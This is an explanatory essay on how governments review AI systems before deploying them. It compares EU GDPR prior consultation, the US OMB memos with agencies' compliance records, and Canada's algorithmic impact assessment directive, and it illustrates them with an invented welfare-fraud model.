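# Mandatory consultation of an independent regulator before governments deploy AI

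## What prior consultation is and what it has to achieve

Prior consultation is a legal duty to submit a planned activity to a regulator and wait for its answer before starting. Data protection law requires it when a planned use of personal data carries a high risk for the people concerned. Many of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that public bodies want to use carry such a risk, because they sort or score people from their records. The best-known version is Article 36 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its wording may change, because member states' governments agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for simplifying the data protection rules, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

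Government AI systems are usually harder to avoid than private ones. A benefit claimant who distrusts the welfare ministry's software cannot switch to another ministry, as a bank customer could switch banks. The government also writes the rules for its own systems and pays the people who check them. Countries differ on how much an outside body should be involved before a system is deployed, and on whether its opinion should be binding.

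### An invented case

Suppose a welfare ministry pays housing support to 500,000 households and wants to find fraud faster. Its analysts train a model on ten years of investigations to score each claim from 0 to 100. Every month, investigators open files on the claims with the highest scores, and the ministry can suspend payments while an investigation runs. Nobody at the ministry has noticed that the model gives single parents high scores because of a flaw in its training data. For most of those ten years, investigators concentrated on single parents, so the records show many frauds by single parents and few by anyone else.

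The ministry is the deploying body, meaning the public body that wants to use the system. Data protection law calls it the "controller". Before it starts, it writes an impact assessment, which Article 35 of the GDPR calls a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The DPIA must describe the planned processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights, and list the measures against those risks. The ministry names wrongful suspension as a risk and, as a safeguard, requires an official to confirm each suspension. An official who sees a score of 97 may still simply go along with it. The risk that remains after the planned safeguards is called the residual risk.

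Whether a ministry must submit its plan for outside review depends on the trigger (the condition that makes review compulsory) and on who decides whether the plan meets it. Under Article 36, the trigger is a high risk in the deploying body's own assessment, so a ministry that rates its risk as low submits nothing. Lawmakers can reduce that discretion by adding a second trigger. Under Article 28 of the EU's law enforcement directive, police and other law enforcement bodies that create a new filing system must consult the regulator if their own assessment finds a high risk, or if the type of processing involves high risk, in particular where it uses new technologies.

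An independent regulator is a public authority that the ministry cannot instruct and whose head it cannot dismiss at will. In Europe this is usually the data protection authority, which enforces data protection law. Examples are the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in the UK and the Garante in Italy.

Real ministries have similar plans. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions. Four weeks earlier, it had told members of parliament in a written answer, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The British trial is therefore milder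 than the invented case, but it could affect many people. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* reports that DWP administers pensions and benefits for around 23 million people and spent £309.5 billion on welfare payments in 2025-26. A model that wrongly flagged one in a hundred of those people would put 230,000 under review.

### Forms of review in order of force

Self-assessment is the least demanding option for the ministry. Its staff complete the impact assessment, a senior official signs it, and the ministry deploys the model. If the law also requires publication, as Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making does, journalists and claimants' groups can read the assessment and object. The bias against single parents will be found before launch only if the ministry's own staff look for it, and they may not want to if the minister has already announced the savings.

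Under a notification rule, the ministry sends the regulator a form describing the model and may then begin. The EU had a general notification duty under its 1995 data protection directive but later dropped it. According to Recital 89 of the GDPR, *Elimination of the general reporting requirement*, notification required money and administrative work and did not always improve protection. Lawmakers replaced it with procedures aimed at high-risk processing. For the housing model, notification would give the regulator something to investigate later, but no one would have to read the form before the first payment stopped.

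Prior consultation adds a waiting period. The ministry submits its assessment to the regulator and holds the launch until it receives an advisory opinion, which it may lawfully decline to follow. Suppose the regulator finds that the training records over-represent single parents and recommends retraining the model. The ministry can still launch the old version, but it would have to explain itself if the opinion became public or a claimant went to court. For some ministers, that prospect is reason enough to follow the advice.

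The pressure grows when the adviser can also issue warnings, order changes, ban processing or impose fines. Article 58 of the GDPR gives every data protection authority these corrective powers, including the power to warn that *intended* processing is likely to break the law. In *Prior Consultation*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission reserves the right to answer a submission with its investigative, corrective or enforcement powers as well as with written advice. A ministry cannot treat silence as consent either, because under Recital 94, *Consultation of the Supervisory Authority*, a regulator that misses its deadline may still prohibit the processing afterwards. But the regulator must then open a case, establish a breach of the law and be ready to defend its order in court. If a model is crude and unfair but not provably in breach of the law, the regulator can only give written advice.

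Prior authorisation shifts the burden of persuasion to the ministry, which may not start the system unless the regulator approves it. Under a strict version of the rule, the ministry may not launch the system if the regulator does not answer. Article 58 separates this power from the power to advise, and a data protection authority holds it only where national law creates it. Member states may create it under Article 36(5) for tasks in the public interest, including social protection, which is the welfare ministry's field. The EU's AI Act also requires authorisation for a few police uses. Its general duties for the high-risk systems listed in its Annex III, which include those used for some decisions on public benefits, will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

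This order ranks the forms by legal force, which is a poor guide to how many bad systems each one stops. An authorisation rule with a narrow trigger may never apply to the housing model. A reviewer who must sign every file may also start rubber-stamping, which means approving files without the scrutiny that could lead to refusal or change.

### What makes a reviewer independent

A government that dislikes a reviewer's answers can pick a more agreeable reviewer, remove the present one, cut the budget or issue instructions. The GDPR addresses all four in Articles 52 to 54. Parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body appoints the members of the data protection authority through a transparent procedure, for terms of at least four years. Members can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions of the job, and they may neither seek nor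 take instructions from anybody. The authority has a separate, public annual budget and chooses its own staff, who answer only to its members. Because a government may still appoint the regulator's head itself, the protection comes mostly from the limits on what it can do to that person afterwards.

The Court of Justice of the EU applied an earlier version of this standard in *European Commission v Austria* in 2012. Austria had a data protection commission, but its managing member was a federal official under supervision, its office was part of the Federal Chancellery, and the Chancellor had an unconditional right to information about all its work. The Court ruled that Austria had failed to meet the requirement of independence. Out-Law News reported that the judges found the Chancellery's supervision of the commission's staff, who were Chancellery officials, incompatible with independence.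 *Court of Justice upholds independence of data protection authorities*, a notice on a later case against Hungary, summarizes the Court's German and Austrian rulings as holding that the "mere risk" of political influence through state scrutiny is enough. The European Commission therefore did not have to show that a chancellor had ever put pressure on anyone.

A central ministry cannot meet this test. A finance or digital ministry that reviewed the fraud model would answer to the same head of government as the welfare ministry. The head of government could replace the reviewing minister at any time, and the reviewing ministry might well be counting on the savings. An ethics board inside the welfare ministry is weaker still, since the minister chooses its members, pays for its meetings and can dissolve it. Such a board can talk to the analysts every day and may spot the skewed records sooner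 than an outside regulator would. But it has no protection if it insists on its finding when the minister wants the system running.

Governments also keep some control over legally independent regulators, mainly through money. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 70 interviews with staff of data protection authorities in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024) found that in most of those states the authority must submit its budget request for approval to the justice ministry or another ministry, which may have the power to reduce it. In one state that ministry also ran large databases of sensitive personal data. A few interviewees pointed out that if an authority never investigates the ministry that approves its budget, it can appear, rightly or wrongly, to have a conflict of interest. Most respondents still regarded their authorities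 as independent, although they were judging their own employers. An underfunded regulator has not necessarily been captured. Regulatory capture means that those a regulator oversees have caused a lasting shift in it from the public interest toward their own interests, and a shortage of staff can produce the same inactivity without such a shift.

### The chance of catching a risky system

For review to prevent harm, the ministry has to submit the system, the reviewer has to see the problem, and somebody has to act on the answer. The chance of catching a risky system before it starts is the product of the three:

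chance of catching it = chance it is submitted × chance the reviewer sees the problem × chance the answer is acted on

Each chance is conditional on the previous step having happened. The second is how often the reviewer correctly objects to a risky system it receives, and the third is how often a correct objection leads the deploying body to change or drop its plan.

The following figures illustrate how the three rates multiply and are not estimates for any country. Of 100 risky systems under an advisory regime, deploying bodies submit 20. The regulator sees the problem in 16 of those, and the bodies act on its advice in about 11, so the other 89 systems go ahead.

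| Arrangement | Submitted | Problem seen | Acted on | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only, few submissions | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.11 |
| Binding answer, few submissions | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Advice only, most systems submitted | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Binding answer, most systems submitted | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.72 |

Making the regulator's answer binding catches five more risky systems in a hundred. Getting nearly all of them submitted, while the advice stays non-binding, catches 39 more. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so if only 20% of risky systems are submitted, even a flawless reviewer with a veto would miss 80% of them. Which reform deserves priority depends on how often deploying bodies submit systems and act on objections in practice. If they already submitted 90% of their risky systems but acted on only 30% of the objections, the regime would catch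 22% of risky systems, and a binding answer would raise that to 72%.

The table also changes one factor at a time, and a real reform may change several. A ministry that fears a veto has more reason to rate its own risks as low. If binding answers cut submissions from 0.2 to 0.14, the whole gain would disappear (0.14 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.11). There is some evidence of such avoidance even where the answer is only advice. Interviewees told FRA of public bodies that had launched a data operation without consulting the authority because they feared or distrusted it. More submissions could also overwhelm the reviewer. If the same staff had to review 90 files instead of 20, they would have less than a quarter of the time for each. The wider trigger would still bring a benefit unless the reviewer's success rate fell from 0.8 to below 0.18. The 0.8 may be too high for AI, since several of FRA's interviewees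 described data protection authorities as mostly unprepared to understand and supervise new technologies.

The ministries that submit their plans may also be the careful ones, in which case a regulator's record on those plans is a poor guide to the plans it never receives. The formula also leaves out deterrence. A ministry that expects an outsider to read its assessment may check its training records and repair the model before anyone asks, and a count of opinions or refusals would miss that. Nor does the formula account for the drawbacks of delaying harmless systems.

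### Four positions

The main regimes fall into four groups, according to who reviews a government AI system and how binding the review is. Under memos from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, officials inside the executive branch review the government's own systems. Canada's directive requires the deploying body to assess its own system and publish the result. Article 36 of the GDPR requires the deploying body to consult an independent regulator about high-risk plans, but the regulator's advice is not itself binding. Prior authorisation laws forbid the deploying body to start until the regulator, or in some cases a court, has agreed.

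## Review inside government: the US OMB memos

Under the OMB memos, an official of the agency that wants to use an AI system decides whether to accept its residual risk. OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), set out the current rules on 3 April 2025 in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

### The case for self-review

An agency's own staff usually know more about a system than an outsider could learn from a file, including how the records came about and which mistakes hurt people. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses AI to help review colonoscopy results, according to *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, an article on the government technology news site FedScoop. The doctors who run VA clinics are better placed than a privacy regulator to judge how many missed growths are too many. M-25-21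 follows the same reasoning. It tells agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of a system, and encourages them to choose officials who are accountable for the results of the program that uses it.

Self-review also keeps the decision accountable to voters, because agency heads answer to an elected president. An independent regulator would be outside that chain of command. If a benefits system wrongly cuts people off under self-review, an identifiable official has signed off on the risk, and voters can hold that official's superiors to account at an election.

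Another objection is that delay harms the people a tool would have helped, if it works. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, complained that buying and security procedures often take so long that agencies receive outdated technology, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, adds that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale. On this view, requiring another approval from a body with no stake in the program would slow agencies further and make them more timid.

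### What M-25-21 requires

The strict rules apply only to high-impact AI. Vought defines this as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, their health and safety, their access to services such as housing and credit, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. Fifteen kinds of use count as high-impact by default, including face recognition in law enforcement, risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter the country, and benefit fraud detection.

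The housing model in the invented case would therefore start out as high-impact. But an official could decide that the score is not a principal basis for suspending anyone, because a person confirms each suspension. The official would only have to notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. Under M-25-21 a system can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision, so the Chief AI Officer could overrule the official. The agency must publish a summary of its reasoning and give OMB the full version on request, but it does not need consent from anyone outside the agency.

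If the system stays in the high-impact category, the agency must test it before deployment and prepare a plan to reduce the risks. If a vendor withholds the code, model and data, staff can query the system and study its answers, or send test data to the vendor and ask for the results.

The agency must also complete an impact assessment before it deploys the system. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. It must include the results of an independent review and the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

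Under M-25-21, the independent reviewer is someone "within the agency who has not been involved in the development". The reviewer has to be independent only of the developers. They may work for the same agency head who wants the system, and the memo provides none of the safeguards that protect a European data protection authority. The reviewer must identify concerns and gaps, and the agency must put any comments in the file and show them to the official who accepts the risk. That official may sign despite the comments. The memo gives the public no right to read them.

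Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. It must also collect feedback and, when appropriate, offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal.

The Chief AI Officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system, including the independent review. The officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would increase overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification by 3 April 2026. An agency that keeps a system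 out of its public inventory must still publish how many requirements it has waived.

The same officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. A White House fact sheet, quoted by the trade outlet MeriTalk, described Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An officer who refuses a waiver may therefore hold up a project that he or she was appointed to champion.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact systems met the minimum practices. They must "safely discontinue" any system that does not comply. The memo sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using such a system. It also creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system would need another legal basis for a lawsuit.

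Some of the most sensitive systems are exempt:

- The minimum practices do not apply to the intelligence agencies.
- The memo does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system, or AI used for basic or applied research, unless the research aims to develop applications for an agency.
- Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

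The Defense Department must follow the practices for its other high-impact systems, but it does not have to list them in an inventory.

### The earlier memo, M-24-10

Most of this system dates from the Biden administration, whose OMB issued M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2024. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia. M-24-10 covered "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, and its threshold was lower than M-25-21's. According to Brookings, it applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while M-25-21 applies only if the AI is a principal basis for one.

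Agencies were slow to comply with that version too. MeriTalk reported an early count of 227 risky uses, 206 of which received extensions of up to a year. Independent evaluation was among the requirements agencies most often asked to postpone. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported that 24 of its 29 deployed risky uses already complied (DHS 2024). However, it had first classed 33 percent of its AI uses as risky, then downgraded several immigration tools and ended at about 20 percent, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

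### The deadline of 3 April 2026

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses at 41 agencies, and the agencies rated 445 of them high-impact. VA reported 215 of these, the Justice Department 114 and DHS 55. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a recount of OMB's file, gives the state of the safeguards for all 445:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
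|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

A blank does not prove that an agency skipped a step. OMB required answers only for fully deployed high-impact systems, and many of the 445 were still in development or on trial. Agencies answered the impact assessment question for 128 entries and reported a finished assessment for 37 of them (29 percent). Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact systems and found that more than 85 percent lacked some of the required information. That share has probably fallen, because VA has since filled in the fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. All these figures rely on agencies' own reports. An earlier audit by the GAO, Congress's audit office, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agency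 inventories.

When the deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses back to pre-deployment or retired them. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no update.

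Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. These may be sensible corrections, since an office assistant is rarely used to make decisions about anyone's rights. The downgrades at law enforcement agencies are harder to accept on trust. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that were no longer labeled risky, including nine Justice Department tools for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

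Agencies across the government declared 110 AI uses not high-impact although they fell into a category that counts as high-impact by default. DHS accounted for 46 of these in January 2026, almost as many as the 51 active uses it rated high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps immigration officers extract information from records when they look for people to arrest or deport. DHS reasoned that ELITE outputs only address data. Brookings found that, within DHS, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) took systems out of the high-impact category when their output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection (CBP) kept such systems in.

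Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that when AI informs a human's decision, it is hard to say whether the AI is a principal basis for it. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would cover far more systems, including some trivial ones, but it would give agencies less room to argue that a system isn't covered.

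The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, has since given agencies more room to treat AI as not high-impact. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening as high-impact by default, but in August 2026 the office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably is not, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026).

Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop found that the Energy Department was one of the few with a waiver in force. Its Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned, even though the department had also rated the tool not high-impact, which meant it needed no waiver. The small number of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, because an official can take a system out of the high-impact category with a single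 written determination, while a waiver requires a written risk assessment, a report to OMB and a new certification every year.

DHS has since made waivers easier to grant under its own rules. Its revised AI directive took effect in September 2026 and lets its Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Bowman objected that the officer can act without review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without notifying Congress or the public. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the conditions in M-25-21 should still apply to the minimum practices, but they don't protect bans that exist only in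 the DHS directive.

### Mobile Fortify

Immigration agents use the phone app Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face or scan their fingerprints. The app sends the data to CBP, whose systems compare them with government records and return possible matches. ICE has used the app since 20 May 2025. More than eight months later, DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* listed it as deployed and high-impact, with the testing, impact assessment, independent review, fail-safe and appeal process all still in progress. In the entry, ICE wrote that it would identify the app's potential impacts during the impact assessment.

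M-25-21 was already in force when ICE launched the app, and it requires the assessment before deployment. But it gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document their compliance, so ICE could argue in January that it still had time. FedScoop reported that the app was still in use in April, and DHS had published nothing to show that the missing steps were complete. ICE may have finished them without saying so, and a partial government shutdown had restricted the department's work for more than 50 days.

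The department's separate privacy procedure did not fill the gap. According to Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight*, ICE deployed the app on the basis of a privacy threshold analysis, a short form used to decide whether a full privacy assessment is needed. The privacy organization EPIC (2025) objected in a letter with other campaign groups that ICE had never carried out a full assessment specific to the app, although the form indicated that one was required.

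In July 2026, more than three months late, DHS filled in most of the missing risk information for its high-impact systems. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that ICE also reclassified a license plate tracking tool as a pilot, which exempts it from the minimum practices, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. CBP downgraded an identity app for travelers without giving a reason and deleted the risk information it had published. ICE also disclosed that a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, though the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. The article does not report what became of the Mobile Fortify entry.

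### Whether internal review is enough

Agencies often know less about their software than about their programs. Brookings found that contractors had helped build 72 percent of the deployed systems whose origin agencies reported. ICE stated in its entry for Mobile Fortify that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the app's models, which belong to CBP. Staff cuts make this worse. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of the cuts. An agency that cannot spare people to check a system's output will also struggle to find a qualified reviewer who had no part in building it.

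The argument from democratic accountability depends on superiors who enforce the rules. OMB could have pressed DHS to switch off its non-compliant systems in April, but OMB belongs to an administration that wants agencies to adopt AI faster. A reviewer with more distance can notice what management has missed. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. In September its inspector general, a watchdog inside the agency but more autonomous than ordinary staff, called for better classification of high-impact uses and an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). But that audit came after the deadline, and an inspector general's recommendations do not delay a launch.

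The evidence on delay is weaker than the argument suggests. Brookings describes obstacles such as scarce technical staff, rigid budgets, security authorizations and slow procurement. One of the longest delays is OMB's own approval of surveys and forms for the public, which can take six to nine months. None of these obstacles is a review of AI by an independent regulator, so they cannot show that such a review would be slower than an internal one. Complaints about delay in Europe are more direct evidence on that question. The obstacles Brookings describes do suggest that any new review needs a short deadline. Brookings also says that public distrust slows adoption, and missing risk information is unlikely to reduce that distrust.

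Internal review has probably stopped some systems. Besides the uses that Labor and VA withdrew, ICE retired its Hurricane Score, which had rated immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. DHS gave no public reason, so the review may not have been the cause. Self-review is supposed to identify harms before launch, but ICE had not done this for Mobile Fortify after eight months of use. Unfinished assessments do not prove that a system harms anyone. The American record supports internal review where an agency is willing to delay its own project, but not relying on internal review alone for the systems that an agency's leaders most want to use.

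## Published self-assessment: Canada's directive

Canada also lets government departments assess their own AI systems, but requires them to publish the result before a system starts operating. The rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. The secretariat is the department that works for the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees federal spending and administration. *Canada Trends and Developments* (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) counts the directive among the first binding rules on automated decisions by a government.

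The directive binds departments as an instruction from the center of government, but it is not an act of Parliament. Its legal force outside the administration is uncertain, so a person harmed by a system that had not been assessed could not count on a court to enforce the directive. The secretariat must review the directive every two years. The fourth review began in 2024 and led to the current version, which dates from 2025.

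### Scope

The directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes cases where an officer makes the final decision and the system only supplies a score, summary or recommendation. Simple rule-based software also counts if it replaces or assists an official's judgment, but a program that only applies an age limit set by regulation does not.

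The directive would cover the housing model from the invented case. The model scores clients to decide whom officials investigate, and the guide lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. The directive would apply even though an official confirms each suspension.

Several arguments that US agencies have used to avoid their own strict rules would be harder to make in Canada. The directive has no "principal basis" test, and its scope comes close to the broader one that Sorelle Friedler preferred. The guide covers software that screens résumés and systems that present an officer with information from several sources, which would probably include a tool like ELITE. Pilots are in scope as soon as their output contributes to decisions about real clients. However, for a system in scope, a department only has to complete the assessment and meet some basic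 duties. The score may still put the system at a level with few further requirements.

The directive also has large gaps. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefits. Provinces and cities have their own rules. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless a department significantly modifies them, and retraining a model does not count if its capabilities stay much the same. National security systems are also exempt, although the secretariat asks departments to follow as many of the directive's requirements as they can without harming security.

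A department that cannot meet a requirement may request an exception. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the project and the department's chief information officer must approve the request before it goes to the government-wide Enterprise Architecture Review Board. Unlike an American waiver, an exception therefore involves people outside the department.

### From questionnaire to impact level

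The core of the directive is the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that the department completes itself. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce that risk. Staff complete it at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch, to check that the answers match the system they have built. They must publish the final version on the government's open data portal in English and French.

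Many questions are factual, such as whether the system uses personal information or keeps learning in use, but others require judgment. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), the department rates the decision's possible effect on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and must explain each rating in writing.

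Suppose the housing ministry answers the risk questions as follows. The numbers of questions and the maximum scores are real, but the ministry's scores are invented.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Housing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 96 |

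The level depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum. Level I runs from 0 to 25 percent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75 and Level IV from 76 to 100. The housing model scores 96 out of 169, or 57 percent, which makes it Level III, "high impact".

The mitigation questions can lower that result. They are worth 77 points in total, and a department that earns at least 80 percent of them may deduct 15 percent from its raw score. If the ministry earns 62 points (81 percent), the calculation is:

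current score = 96 × 0.85 = 81.6

81.6 ÷ 169 = 48 percent, which is Level II

With 61 mitigation points (79 percent), the ministry would get no deduction and the model would stay at Level III. A single point therefore determines whether the ministry's top official has to approve the system and whether a human must make the final decision. The same is true of any system with a raw score between about 85 and 99. A team just short of the threshold has an incentive to gain the missing point, either by adding a useful safeguard or merely by answering a question more generously.

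The ministry could also earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 points. The other 67, for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, make up 87 percent of the total, which is enough to qualify.

Severe harm does not guarantee a high level either. The questions on the decision and its impact are together worth 60 points, 36 percent of the maximum. A system with the worst answers to all of them would still need about 25 points from the other areas to reach Level III. Most dangerous systems would get those points because they tend to use sensitive data and complex models. But because the score combines the severity of the harm with technical matters, such as whether the system takes data from network-connected devices, a simple tool with grave effects can score lower than its effects warrant.

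The score can also be lower because staff lack information. The secretariat tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is sensible for mitigation questions, where they lose credit, but on risk questions it makes the system look safer. The housing ministry's risk score would not reflect the flaw in its records, because the ministry does not know about it.

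The written answers may help more than the score here. The 2025 wording asks whether the training data contain biases that could make discrimination more likely. A department that answers "no" must describe how it confirmed this, and one that answers "unsure" must explain why. If the housing ministry wrote that its data came from ten years of its own investigations, a claimants' group could ask whom the investigators had chosen to investigate. An outsider could find bias in the data this way without access to the model, provided the ministry's answer is detailed enough and someone reads it.

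The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a raw impact score of 30 for a machine-learning tool that helps manage the workload of Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit. Under an earlier version of the questionnaire, that score put the tool at Level I, the lowest level, so the department needed no peer review and did not have to notify claimants. That may have been the right result for a tool that sets the order of work, but the department that wanted the tool answered the questionnaire itself.

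### What each level requires

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published the planned wording of the new requirements in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The table combines that draft with the current guidance on peer review.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published impact assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
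| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Published review or summary | None | Before launch | Before launch | Before launch |
| Final decision by a human | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is the senior official in charge of the program that uses the system, and the deputy head is the most senior official in the department. The earlier directive already required a human decision and higher approval at Levels III and IV. It required no approval at Levels I and II, so the draft added a requirement there, although it assigned approval to the official who runs the program.

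The line between Levels II and III matters most to the people affected. At Level II, software may refuse someone a benefit without any official looking at the case, though staff take part in quality checks and can override the system. Under the draft, a client refused a benefit at Level II or above must receive a plain-language explanation of the main factors that led to the result. The draft also extended to Level I the duty to announce that an automated system is being used.

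In the housing example, the deduction for mitigation would remove the requirement that a human make the final decision. If the ministry stopped having an official confirm suspensions, it would have to update its assessment because the system's function would have changed. But the ministry would answer the assessment questions itself, and if the score stayed at Level II, the directive would allow full automation.

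### Peer review

Peer review is the main external check in the directive, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lets the department select its own reviewers. They can be academics, researchers from civil society groups, private vendors, federal, provincial or municipal officials, or members of an advisory board that the secretariat designates. They need at least five years of relevant experience, or a combination of education and experience that the department finds acceptable. The secretariat recommends experts from outside the department but does not require them. A Level IV system could in principle go ahead after two reviews by other government employees.

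Reviewers must declare conflicts of interest, including personal ties, earlier work on the system and payment for the review. The department decides whether it has dealt with a conflict well enough to sign the agreement. The guide also warns against departments reviewing each other's systems, since each would have a reason to be lenient. Even a reviewer with no declared conflict may hope to be hired again, and nobody outside the department helps choose the reviewer.

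The reviewer should first check the answers in the impact assessment against the evidence. If some answers look wrong, the reviewer should stop until the department has discussed and addressed them. This check is valuable because every later requirement depends on the impact level. However, it does not catch systems that a department has wrongly scored at Level I, since those never reach a reviewer.

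The reviewer then examines the quality of the data, possible bias, privacy, security and the model itself. The guide says reviewers should have access to the model "where possible" but don't have to reproduce its results. For the housing model, the documents might be enough, because an expert who asked how the ministry had gathered its training records would have a good chance of finding the bias. A flaw that appears only when someone runs the model on new cases would be easier to miss.

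The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. The department must then publish the full review or a plain-language summary before launch. It can choose the summary for reasons of security, privacy or intellectual property if it gives a clear justification. The department writes the summary itself, in consultation with the reviewer. The guide also obliges reviewers to keep the process confidential as far as laws and policies require, so a reviewer who finds the summary too mild may have little freedom to say so publicly.

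The department must respond to the review, but it may reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. The secretariat encourages departments to publish their responses but does not require them to. Readers could therefore learn that an expert found a serious problem without learning whether anyone fixed it.

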